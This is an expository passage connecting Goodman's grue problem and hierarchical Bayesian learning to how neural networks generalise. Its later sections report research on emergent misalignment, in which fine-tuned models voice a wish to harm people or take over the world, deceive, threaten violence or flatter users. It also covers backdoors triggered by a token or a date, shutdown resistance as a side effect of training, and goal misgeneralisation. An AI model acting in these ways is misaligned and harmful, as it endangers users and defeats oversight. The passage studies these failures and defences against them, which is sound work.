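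Xu and Tenenbaum mention a grue-like meaning for "dog", true of dogs first observed before next Monday and of cats first observed after it. Their tree has no such cluster, so the model gives this meaning a prior of zero. The students' choices could not have revealed such a meaning anyway, because a student who understood "fep" this way and played the game before Monday would have picked the same photographs as everyone else.

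Some exclusions of this sort are unavoidable, because the size principle does not help Mitchell's unbiased learner decide which other numbers belong. If every set of numbers from 1 to 100 has the same prior probability, then after the teacher's four examples every other number has the same probability of belonging, about 48 per cent.

### A shark that looks like a dolphin

Once people have a kind, they still have to decide which properties to extend across it. Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, tested whether four-year-olds extend properties by category or by appearance. In one of twenty sets of pictures, a child learned that a tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and that a dolphin pops above the water to breathe. The experimenter then showed the child a shark that looked much more like the dolphin, called the shark a fish, and asked how it breathes.

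The children answered by category 68 per cent of the time, and 73 per cent in a repeat of the experiment with new children. When the experimenter called the shark a dolphin, so that its name and its looks agreed, children gave the matching answer 88 per cent of the time. Children who saw the shark alone, with no information about the other animals, gave the category answer 53 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce. No child in the original experiment or the repeat consistently answered by appearance. Adults given harder questions, such as which way an artery leaves a bird's heart, answered by category 86 per cent of the time.

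The children did not extend everything in this way. When asked about weight or another property that depends on how a thing looks or is built, they chose by category only 49 per cent of the time. Four of the twenty children consistently chose by category even here, four consistently chose by appearance, and the rest followed neither consistently. When the children only had to choose a coloured dot to put on a picture, they chose by category 57 per cent of the time, which was not reliably different from chance. Many four-year-olds therefore already treat "breathes underwater" as projectible across fish and are less willing to treat "weighs 20 pounds" that way. Gelman and Markman, citing Goodman, remark that nobody has been able to characterise the limits adults put on such inferences.

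The word "fish" helped the children a good deal by showing them which things belonged together. Hearing the same word twice may simply have made the two pictures seem more alike, so Gelman and Markman also tried using different words for the two members of a category, such as "rabbit" and "bunny". The children still went by category 63 per cent of the time. But *When Looks Are Everything* describes four- and five-year-olds who learned to sort invented, animal-like creatures by category and then ignored the categories when predicting the creatures' other properties. The two findings may be compatible, because a four-year-old has had some experience of fish and could reasonably expect them to have hidden properties in common, while an invented category gives her no reason to expect this. If that is the explanation, children must somehow learn which categories to trust, and for which properties.

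### Goodman's bags of marbles

Goodman had described how such learning might work. Suppose someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some contain only black marbles and the rest only white ones. She then draws one black marble from a new bag. One marble would normally be weak evidence about the others in its bag, but here she can reasonably conclude that the whole bag is black. She relies on the overhypothesis that each bag in the stack is uniform in colour. She can't use it alone to predict the colour of a new bag, but it rules out so many possibilities that one marble is enough.

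Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned this into a statistical model that learns about single bags and about the whole stack at the same time. Two numbers describe the stack. *β* is the average share of black marbles, and *α* measures how mixed the individual bags are. If *α* is close to zero, nearly every bag is all black or all white. If it is large, every bag has about the same mixture as the stack as a whole. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next one is black is

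(*αβ* + 1) / (*α* + 1)

With *β* = 0.5, this comes to about 0.95 if *α* is 0.1 and about 0.55 if *α* is 10, so the same marble is much stronger evidence in the stack with the lower *α*.

The learner has to estimate *α* from the bags it has already emptied. After ten all-black bags and ten all-white ones, if it draws one black marble from a new bag, it predicts that about 99 per cent of that bag is black. If *α* is instead fixed at its starting value of 1, the learner predicts 75 per cent, however uniform the earlier bags were.

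People seem to reason in much the same way. In 1983 Richard Nisbett and his colleagues asked participants to imagine meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. Participants concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but estimated that far fewer were obese. Many explained that skin colour is uniform within a tribe but body weight varies. The model produces the same pattern if its earlier data consist of twenty tribes, each uniform in skin colour and with an obesity rate between 10 and 40 per cent.

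Children can acquire an overhypothesis too. By the age of two, they usually extend a new word for an object to other objects of the same shape, rather than the same colour or texture. In 2002 Linda Smith and her colleagues taught this habit to 17-month-olds, some months before they would normally develop it. They used four invented categories, each represented by two objects with the same shape but different sizes, colours and textures. After eight weeks, they showed the children an object from a new category and asked them to choose another of the same kind from three objects, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. The children chose the shape match 70 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent in a second experiment, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. They also learned more names for everyday objects than they would have without the training.

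Kemp and colleagues' model learns a similar preference from the same eight objects. It also explains why two objects per category were enough. If a learner can see only 64 marbles, the best way to teach it that bags are uniform is to show it two from each of 32 bags. Showing it 32 from each of two bags teaches it a lot about those bags but little about bags in general, and showing it one from each of 64 bags teaches it nothing about uniformity.

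One of Smith's results does not fit the model. When the experimenters left out the invented names and said only "here is one, here is another", the children did not extend the preference for shape to new categories. The model predicts that they would have, provided they understood which objects went together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children may not have understood this, but they acknowledge a need for more work on the model and more experiments.

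### The prior above the prior

An overhypothesis seems to supply what the learner lacked, a preference among features that comes from experience, but learning that preference is also induction. The model could estimate *α* only because it started with a prior for *α*. One could ask where that prior came from, and if it was learned from an earlier prior, the same question applies to that one, without end.

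Kemp and colleagues accept that someone has to supply the prior at the top, but reply that it can be simple and weak. Their prior for *α* slightly favours uniform bags, their prior for *β* treats all averages alike, and the model behaves in much the same way if the designer makes the preference for uniform bags stronger or weaker. A single prior that covered all the bags directly and gave the same predictions would look extremely complicated. The designer can replace it with two simple assumptions one level up, and the model can learn the rest from the data. This is a fairly convincing answer to the regress, because nobody has to tell the learner that shape matters more than colour.

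But someone has to specify shape and colour as the features to compare, and the model assumes that the learner can recognise a new shape as a shape. Suppose the marbles are green or blue, and someone examined every marble in the earlier bags before *t*. If the marbles in one of those bags are all the same colour, they are also all grue or all bleen. One learner records the marbles as green or blue, and another records them as grue or bleen. With the same weak prior and the same counts, they arrive at the same low value of *α*. Each then sees one green marble drawn before *t* from a new bag whose other marbles nobody will examine until after *t*. The first learner expects the rest to be green, while the second expects them to be grue, and therefore blue.

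The prior can be weak about which of the listed features matter, but a weak prior of this kind doesn't affect which features are listed, as Titelbaum's theorem would lead one to expect. People may get part of their list from the innate sense of similarity that Quine described and part from the words their community has entrenched. Evolution can hardly account for all of it, because most adults find "multiple of ten" a more natural concept than "multiple of ten except 20 and 70", which does not seem natural to them.

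Given a sensible list, overhypotheses could still help the burrito maker a lot. If it saw a few examples of each of thirty dishes, collected over many years, and their levels of radioactive carbon were recorded, it could learn that examples of the same dish vary in this level but are never poisonous. It could then apply both lessons to its twenty burritos. But if all thirty dishes came from the year of the gamma-ray burst, the carbon level would be uniform within each dish. The burrito maker would then be more confident that burritos have to be radioactive than if it had seen only burritos.

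## Which dimensions do neural networks extend?

The learner in the thirty-dishes example compared only the features somebody had listed for it. A neural network usually has no such list. It is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which training changes little by little until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody chooses the network's predicates, but it still treats new cases in a particular way, and researchers can find out what that way is.

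To find out which feature a network extends, researchers train it on cases where two features always agree and then show it cases where they differ. Suppose every positive example is a red triangle and every negative example is a blue circle. Colour and shape fit these examples equally well. If the trained network accepts a red circle and rejects a blue triangle, it has extended colour rather than shape. The gemologist could not run this test on "green" and "grue" before *t*, because no stone examined by then could be one without being the other.

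The test can distinguish only the features that its designers thought to vary separately. If all the red shapes were also brighter than the blue ones, a network that accepts the red circle may be responding to brightness rather than color.

### Textures and coins

In ordinary photographs, a cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. Robert Geirhos and his colleagues (2019) made pictures in which the two conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96 per cent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with about 22 per cent for a standard network trained on ordinary photographs. Most two-year-olds, unlike this network, extend new words by shape. The same network design mostly went by shape when trained on different pictures, so the design does not make a preference for texture inevitable.

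Networks also use features that people do not notice. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people saw no difference, but a trained network put each one in a new category. They relabelled each photograph with that category, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", and trained a second network only on these pictures. Although the labels looked wrong to people, the second network classified about 63 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, choosing from ten categories. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats and help to identify them.

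The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) connected this finding with Goodman's riddle. If a feature predicts well but no person can see it, we need to know whether it is a real respect in which cats are alike or something more like grue. Buckner argued that it might be an artefact of the way a network processes patterns in the data. He compared it to lens flare, which comes from the way light interacts with a camera. Lens flare can mislead someone who takes it for part of the scene, but someone who understands how it arises can use it to locate the sun. Buckner concluded that scientists need a theory of these artefacts before they can decide which ones to rely on. The comparison with grue is imperfect, because these features had already given correct predictions on photographs outside the training set, whereas every correct prediction based on grue could also have been based on green. But those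 photographs came from the same source as the training set, so the features might still fail to predict well elsewhere.

The same ambiguity affects systems that act. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully.

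Rohin Shah and his colleagues (2022) called this goal misgeneralisation. By their definition, it occurs when a model that did well in training meets a new situation and:

- its capabilities include those it would need to achieve the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The definition distinguishes the CoinRun agent from one that falls into a pit because it never learned to jump. But any behaviour is consistent with some contrived goal, so the last condition is informative only if we restrict the goals to reasonably natural ones. "Reach the end of the level" and "keep moving right" both fit what the CoinRun agent did.

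Langosco's team also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It tended to prefer the gem, apparently extending colour rather than shape. Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek (2023) trained more than a thousand agents on a simpler version of the maze and found that the agents detected the goal through one of the channels that make up a colour image. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and retraining with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices during training) could change an agent's preference. So the agents had used a narrower predicate than the researchers' "colour".

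### Insecure code

A large language model is a network trained to continue text. Developers often fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples for a particular purpose. In 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. None of this was in the training examples. Betley's team called the effect **emergent misalignment**. A misaligned model is roughly one that acts against what its makers and users want.

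Every answer in these examples was insecure code and was also bad for the person who had asked. A model that learned only to write insecure code would otherwise behave as before, but GPT-4o seemed to extend something closer to the harm.

Betley's team also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as educational material. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither produced the effect. The educational version is the more informative control because it also contained insecure code, but the user apparently wanted examples of flaws and so was not harmed by getting them. The flaws alone therefore do not explain the misbehaviour.

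The size of the effect depends a good deal on the questions. Betley's team reported a misalignment rate of 20 per cent on eight questions they had selected because the answers were interesting, and 6 per cent on the forty-eight questions they had committed to in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein replaced these questions with 240 sentence openings for a model to complete, and had another language model score the completions. For each model, they compared a version trained on insecure code with a version trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning may make a model behave somewhat worse. One opening was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

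The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Misaligned answers rose by 13.4 percentage points on the sentence openings and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. The result for twelve open models, whose weights anyone can download, was much weaker:

| Model | Parameters | Effect with one random seed | Effect with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | yes | yes |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | yes | yes |
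| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | no | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | no | yes |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | no | yes |
| The other seven | 4 to 120 billion | no consistent effect | no consistent effect |

Larger models tended to show a larger effect, with a correlation of 0.67 across thirteen models including GPT-4o. Most of this correlation comes from the few models above 200 billion parameters, so it is better evidence that something changes at large sizes than that every increase in size adds risk. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study, which found misalignment rates well below 1 per cent in open models.

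Other training sets produce the effect more reliably. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues created new sets of narrowly harmful examples. They also reported that experts surveyed before the original discovery was published had not expected it. Three widely used sets contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on these sets gave misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent, respectively, of questions outside the training subject. All twelve models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became more misaligned.

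The medical result is stronger evidence that the behaviour spreads, but weaker evidence that it spreads far. Someone who gives reckless advice about medicine and then about money is still giving reckless advice, just on a different subject. Going from flawed code to threats of violence is a much larger change, and few of the open models did so consistently.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found that their susceptibility to misalignment covered almost the full range of its scale. The two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, but age did not predict the order of the others. Every model also became less coherent after the training, and two lost more than five percentage points of general ability. Some of the apparent misalignment may therefore be damage, which can make a model give bad answers without giving it a bad disposition.

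Small details of the examples can matter too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), further training on a small amount of harmless data reversed the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the same rapid recovery at first, but traced most of it to the length of the answers in the training data, which had unintentionally varied along with whether the answers were good or bad. Once the researchers removed the difference in length while keeping the meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

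### Old names for birds

Traits other than misbehaviour also spread in this way. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and his co-authors trained a language model on outdated bird names. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

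Here the narrow concept is "use the old name when the subject is birds", and the broad one is "answer as someone in the nineteenth century would". Using an old bird name fits both. Old bird names are harmless, so the result also shows that broad extension does not require harmful examples.

Boyd's account of kinds makes this extension look fairly sensible. The bird names, spelling, manners and scientific beliefs of a period occur together in its books because the same people wrote them. A language model trained on such books has processed many instances of this cluster, but probably very few texts by writers who used nineteenth-century names for birds and were up to date about everything else. The model's developers may still have wanted exactly that combination, and the training examples didn't indicate whether they did.

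There is less evidence for the bird-name result than for the insecure-code result. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* describes a variant in which the examples appear in the model's prompt and its parameters stay fixed. Some datasets produced a new persona (a consistent character in the model's answers) in three models, but the bird names did not. This does not refute the original finding, because the experiment may have failed only because a prompt influences a model less than training does. Ye and colleagues produced a nineteenth-century persona in a small model by training it on other sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers. When they trained five other models on each set, 85 per cent of the sets had the same effect in all five. This supports the general claim that narrow data can change the period a model seems to answer from, though it does not replicate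 the bird-name experiment.

### How far the behaviour spreads

If training had switched GPT-4o from good to evil, it should misbehave about equally on every subject. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 822 real user requests to chatbots, each with a possible harmful answer. A language model represents each request internally as a long list of numbers. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far each request's list was from the average list for requests in the training examples. After fine-tuning, they scored how harmful the answers were.

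The closer a request was to the training examples, the more harmful the answer tended to be. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07. The −0.73 probably overstates the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 requests and reported the best-performing layer of each network. They also found that open-ended requests tended to lie closer to the three sets of bad advice, so part of the apparent effect of distance may come from open-endedness. They found no such tendency for insecure code, so open-endedness does not explain that result.

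Distance here is again a measure of similarity, and the network's internal representation determines the respects in which things count as similar. Goodman's objection to similarity therefore still applies, but researchers can now measure these respects, which may differ from the ones people would choose. Li and colleagues rewrote training sets to change the format but keep the content. In one version, a user asks what music the model likes, and it says it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the other, the user asks for code that returns the model's favourite music, and the code returns the same sentence. Training on unpopular tastes like this one can also cause emergent misalignment. Changing the format reduced the rate of misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average, although to a person the format hardly seems relevant to whether the speaker has bad taste.

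Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked at the relation between two rates: how often a model gives unsafe answers on the subject of its training, and how often it does so on another subject. They trained five models of different kinds and varied the settings of the training, such as its length and the amount of data. They then converted each rate to a probit, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. A rate of 50 per cent has a probit of 0, and a rate of 84 per cent has a probit of about 1. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a straight line:

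probit of the rate on the new subject ≈ *α* + *β* × probit of the rate on the training subject

The slope *β* measures how readily the behaviour spreads. If *α* is −0.5 and *β* is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50 per cent of medical questions will also give them to about 31 per cent of questions about home repairs. If further training raises the medical rate to 84 per cent, the rate for home repairs will rise to about 54 per cent.

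In the actual experiment with medical advice and home repairs, the line accounted for 97 per cent of the variation, even though the models came from different companies. Changing the training settings mostly moved a model along the line. Even weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters meant to discourage a network from fitting its examples too closely, changed the slope by at most 0.13. The slope did depend on which layers the training could change. It was 0.63 when training was limited to the first three layers and 0.37 when it was limited to the last three.

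The same line did not fit every model well. When Mukherjee and colleagues used four models to predict the fifth, the predictions typically accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in unsafe answers, but 94 per cent for sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. Sycophancy also spread more completely, with models flattering users about as often on new subjects as on the one they were trained on.

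### Why the broader concept may win

The size principle predicts the opposite of emergent misalignment. If the teacher had meant harmful answers of every kind, thousands of examples that are all code would be a far greater coincidence than three Dalmatians in a row. A learner who followed the principle should therefore strongly favor the narrow concept.

But fine-tuning does not usually treat that coincidence as evidence, because it adjusts only how probable the model makes each answer given the request. Schreiber and Goldstein, for instance, scored their models only on the answers. A model that gives programmers insecure code and treats everyone else well therefore fits the examples as well as one that harms everyone, if both give the same answers to the programmers in the training set. As with the four numbers that the teacher only confirmed, the likelihoods are equal, so the choice depends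 on some other preference.

A very small model shows what that preference might be. Suppose a network's tendency to give a harmful answer is a score

*s* = *b* + *wz*

where *z* is the strength of an internal signal that the request is about code. The parameter *b* affects every request, and *w* matters only when the signal is present. Both start at zero. On the training requests *z* has the value *a*, and training must raise *s* to 1. On unrelated requests *z* is zero, so *s* is just *b*.

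The narrow solution is *b* = 0 and *w* = 1/*a*, and the broad one is *b* = 1 and *w* = 0. Both fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the error. For every step of size 1 in *b* it takes a step of size *a* in *w*, so at any moment *b* = *k* and *w* = *ka* for some number *k*. The score on the training requests is then *k*(1 + *a*²), and it reaches 1 when *k* = 1/(1 + *a*²). Since *b* equals *k*, this is also the score on every unrelated request:

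| Strength of the code signal, *a* | Score on requests for code | Score on unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 |

Nearly all of the harmful tendency spreads to other subjects when the signal is weak, and hardly any does when it is strong, even though the examples are the same in every row. Measuring the signal in units nine times smaller would turn 1/3 into 3 and change a broad learner into a narrow one, much as recording flow instead of radius changed which pipes looked typical. In this sense the training method is language-dependent, and the language is the network's internal representation.

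The small model also produces something like Mukherjee and colleagues' line. Stopping training early or penalizing large parameters changes *k* but not the ratio of the two scores. If the score adds to the probit of the probability of a harmful answer, the points for different training settings fall on one straight line. Preventing *b* from changing would alter the slope, as restricting training to certain layers did in the experiments. Real networks are far more complicated, and the small model does not explain why networks from different companies share roughly the same slope. They may have learned similar internal signals from similar text.

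Researchers have found the same sort of preference in other networks. Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen (2020) trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. The trained networks tended to represent the feature that was easier to read off before training. Hermann and other colleagues (2023) then distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. Networks with at least one hidden layer between input and output often relied on the more available feature even when it predicted less well. Networks without a hidden layer were much less biased. This is expected when one feature predicts better, because one pair of weights then fits the data best, whatever the units. In the small model the two parameters fit equally well, so the strength of the signal determines which one the model relies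 on more.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and their colleagues asked more directly whether the general solution is easier for a language model to learn than the narrow one. They compared the two kinds of solution on loss (the remaining error on the training examples), parameter norm (the overall size of the change to the model's parameters) and stability (how little disturbing the parameters raises the loss). According to Li and colleagues, Soligo, Turner and their colleagues argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

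The small model shows how norm can favour a broad solution. When *a* is 1/3, the purely narrow solution needs *w* = 3 and the purely broad one needs only *b* = 1, so the narrow change is three times as large. The same may be true of a language model if its earlier training gave it a strong general representation of harmful answers and only a weak one of harmful answers confined to code. But this doesn't explain why the earlier training made one representation stronger than the other.

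One proposal is that the model has learned to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning selects one of them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified a pattern of internal activity that it calls a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made a model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. On this view, the examples of insecure code are evidence about which character is answering. Someone who quietly gives a stranger dangerous code is probably untrustworthy in other ways too, but a teacher who shows a class a flaw need not be. This would explain why the educational control had no effect.

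Li and colleagues dispute the proposal. When they told ordinary models to act evil, the harm in the answers had no consistent relation to how far the requests were from the insecure-code examples, but after fine-tuning it did. This doesn't rule out a persona, which could also appear more strongly on requests that resemble its training. Their other experiment is harder to reconcile with a single evil persona. In one model trained on bad medical advice, they removed the internal direction associated with its own misbehaviour, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent. When they instead removed the direction found in a version trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.28 per cent. The two kinds of training had evidently changed the model differently. Models trained on medical and on financial advice, by contrast, had very similar directions, so several bad personas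 might fit the evidence better than one.

The timing of the misalignment also complicates the claim that the broad solution is easier. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models at intervals during training. Where insecure code caused misalignment, the models had on average learned 93 per cent of the coding task before the misalignment became statistically detectable. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, this took only 8 of the 40 training steps. If the broad solution were easier from the start, we would expect the misbehaviour to appear while the models were learning to write insecure code.

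*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) suggests a way to reconcile the two findings. Grokking is the sudden improvement of a network on new cases long after it has fitted its training examples. The paper's explanation is that a general solution can be more efficient than a memorised one but take longer to learn, so the network memorises first and switches to the general solution later. Something similar might happen with insecure code. But in grokking, the general solution performs the same task better, whereas threatening strangers does not improve a model's insecure code. The misalignment may also have begun earlier and been too small for the tests to detect. With medical advice, it became detectable after only 38.6 per cent of the task. That result fits the small model better, since its two scores rise together.

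### Predicting the extension

Knowing that networks prefer some features to others would be more useful if someone could predict those preferences from the training data. Developers have already missed important cases. Ye and colleagues cite one reported by the AI company Anthropic, which discovered only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a set of examples about business skills had made the model more dishonest.

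*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem in models released in late 2025. The researchers searched for prompts that made a model apply a trained behaviour where it did not belong, then reworded the prompts to check that the failures were not flukes. The failure rate for one behaviour, labelled "rebut", was 52 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. These rates apply to prompts chosen because they caused trouble, so they do not show how often an ordinary user would notice a failure.

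To study prediction, Ye and colleagues used an automated search to collect 6,575 small training sets, each of which made a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours. Many of the sets looked ordinary. One consisted of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated, distressed apologies. About 72 per cent of the sets had the same effect in all five other models tested, including one eight times the size of the model used in the search, so these side effects are not just peculiarities of one network.

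The researchers then asked machine-learning specialists to read some of the sets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would produce. An answer counted as correct if the set produced that behaviour at all. Most sets produced several, so guessing would have been right half the time, and the specialists were right 63 per cent of the time. Carelessness does not explain the low score, because the specialists had passed an attention check and their accuracy rose with their confidence.

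A leading language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86 per cent of the time on the same sets. That score may overstate its skill, because when it missed the behaviour that a set had been selected to produce, it usually answered that the trained model would resist being shut down, an answer that was correct for 67 per cent of the sets. If only the selected behaviour counts as correct, the language model scored 57 per cent and the specialists 21 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. The language model may have done better than the specialists because it groups things in some of the same ways as the trained models, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

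Ye and colleagues kept only sets that had a side effect, so their collection does not show how common such side effects are. Ordinary testing also cannot find every condition on which a behaviour depends. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study in which three safety measures made misbehaviour rarer, but some remained and appeared only in response to particular cues. A model's behaviour can even be made to depend on the date, as in Goodman's definition of grue.

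Some of the effects in Ye and colleagues' collection also disappeared when they trained the same model on the same data again. Many had been small, so ordinary variation between runs may have pushed them below the threshold for being counted. But the maze agents' preferences also varied with the random seed, and three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned with one seed and not with the other. In such cases, which feature the network extends depends partly on chance, as well as on the examples and the network's design.

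## How can the intended dimension be specified?

Developers who can't predict which feature a network will extend can still try to influence the outcome. They can add examples, describe the unwanted behaviour in the training data, change the network's internal activity during training, or clarify cases it flags as doubtful. These methods all supply information about which predicates to project, but differ in how much developers must already know.

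### Examples that separate the features

The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level because the coin was always there in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomising only 2 per cent of the levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and randomising more levels helped further. An agent that ignored the coin in the 2 per cent mixture would have missed at most one coin in fifty, so even a slight loss of reward can change which goal an agent learns.

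Other tasks need more variety. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, the researchers first put the cheese in the top right corner and then anywhere within a region around it. The agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. A learner that eliminated hypotheses would have dropped "go to the corner" the first time the cheese was somewhere else, but a network can keep using a feature that is right most of the time.

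Examples that separate the intended dimension from others don't have to cover every case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level. If they had learned the narrowest concept that fit those examples, they would have found coins only in the rightmost fifth. In this case, the network's tendency to generalize beyond its examples produced the behavior the designers wanted.

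Training only on separating examples can also hurt performance on ordinary ones. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earns a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Agents trained where keys were scarce kept collecting keys they didn't need when keys were plentiful. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained agents on mixtures of ordinary levels, which don't distinguish the two goals, and levels that do. The agents did well on ordinary levels with every mixture except the one that contained no ordinary levels.

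To build these mixtures, the researchers had to suspect that location might matter and be able to move the coin. The burrito designer could likewise vary the kitchen, but could not collect examples from next year.

### Stating the unwanted trait

**Inoculation prompting**, which two groups published in October 2025, needs no new examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe a procedure with three steps:

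1. Write a short instruction that asks for the unwanted trait.
2. Put the instruction in front of the training examples and fine-tune the model as usual.
3. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

One experiment fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model carried both habits over to unrelated requests. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated requests in English, though still often in capitals. When the examples began with an instruction to use capitals, it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The training answers were the same each time, and only the instruction determined which feature the model extended.

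The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the examples of insecure code, and the trained model gave far fewer misaligned answers on other subjects, though it still wrote insecure code. The same sentence also worked for the examples of unpopular tastes, which contain nothing harmful.

The instruction has to describe the trait, but the description can be fairly general. An instruction that said the model's code often contained a subtle error prevented most of the misalignment, but a similarly worded one that left out the error did not. In another experiment, the model learned to misbehave only when a particular string of characters appeared in the request. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" largely prevented this without naming the string. A developer worried about a model that changes its behaviour at *t*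 might therefore be able to prevent the change without knowing *t*, but would have to suspect that the behaviour depended on a date.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. The small model of a network's tendency to give harmful answers shows how this could work. With a weak code signal (*a* = 1/3), training raised the score to 1 on requests for code and 0.9 on everything else. Suppose the instruction alone raises the score on the training requests to 0.8. Training then has to add only 0.2, which brings the score on unrelated requests without the instruction to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

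Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found a result consistent with this when they tested the method in four settings in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. Instructions that drew out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training also prevented more of it when used in training. Developers can therefore compare instructions by testing them on the model before training. But the small model also predicts that the score on requests for code will fall to 0.2 without the instruction, whereas the real model went on writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues attribute this to their instruction, which described general malice rather than the coding habit. If so, training still had to teach the habit itself.

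The explanation also covers the earlier control, in which a user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Tan and colleagues argue that the educational setting worked as an inoculation. In both cases, the added text gives the model a reason for the answers it sees, whereas a box of twenty burritos comes with no reason for its contents.

Inoculation doesn't remove the behaviour completely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" instruction were still misaligned under various other instructions, including a benign one. Tan and colleagues had noticed that the instruction "You write insecure code" could bring the misalignment back. The model may have learned to misbehave when it receives a certain kind of instruction, so a developer who tests it only without instructions would miss the problem.

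*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the inoculation to an earlier stage of training. After later fine-tuning on risky advice, one of the inoculated models gave misaligned answers to 21 per cent of questions on the fine-tuning subject, compared with 49 per cent without inoculation. On other subjects, the rates were 17 and 41 per cent. The protection extended to risky advice even in some models inoculated only against other kinds of unsafe behaviour. The ordinary method did better on the fine-tuning subject and about equally well elsewhere, so the new version is not yet an improvement.

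### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, also from 2025, changes the network's internal activity instead of its instructions. Tan and colleagues cite it among methods that intervene on a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. A concept often corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these lists. If *h* is the list and *d* is the direction, scaled to length 1, then removing the concept means replacing *h* with

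*h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*

where *h* · *d* measures how far *h* points along *d*. If *h* is (3, 4) and *d* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The network goes through training without the concept and gets it back afterwards.

In the small model, removing the general tendency during training keeps *b* at zero, so training has to rely entirely on *w*, which affects only requests for code and rises to 3. When the developers stop removing the tendency, *b* is still zero, so the score on unrelated requests is 0 instead of 0.9.

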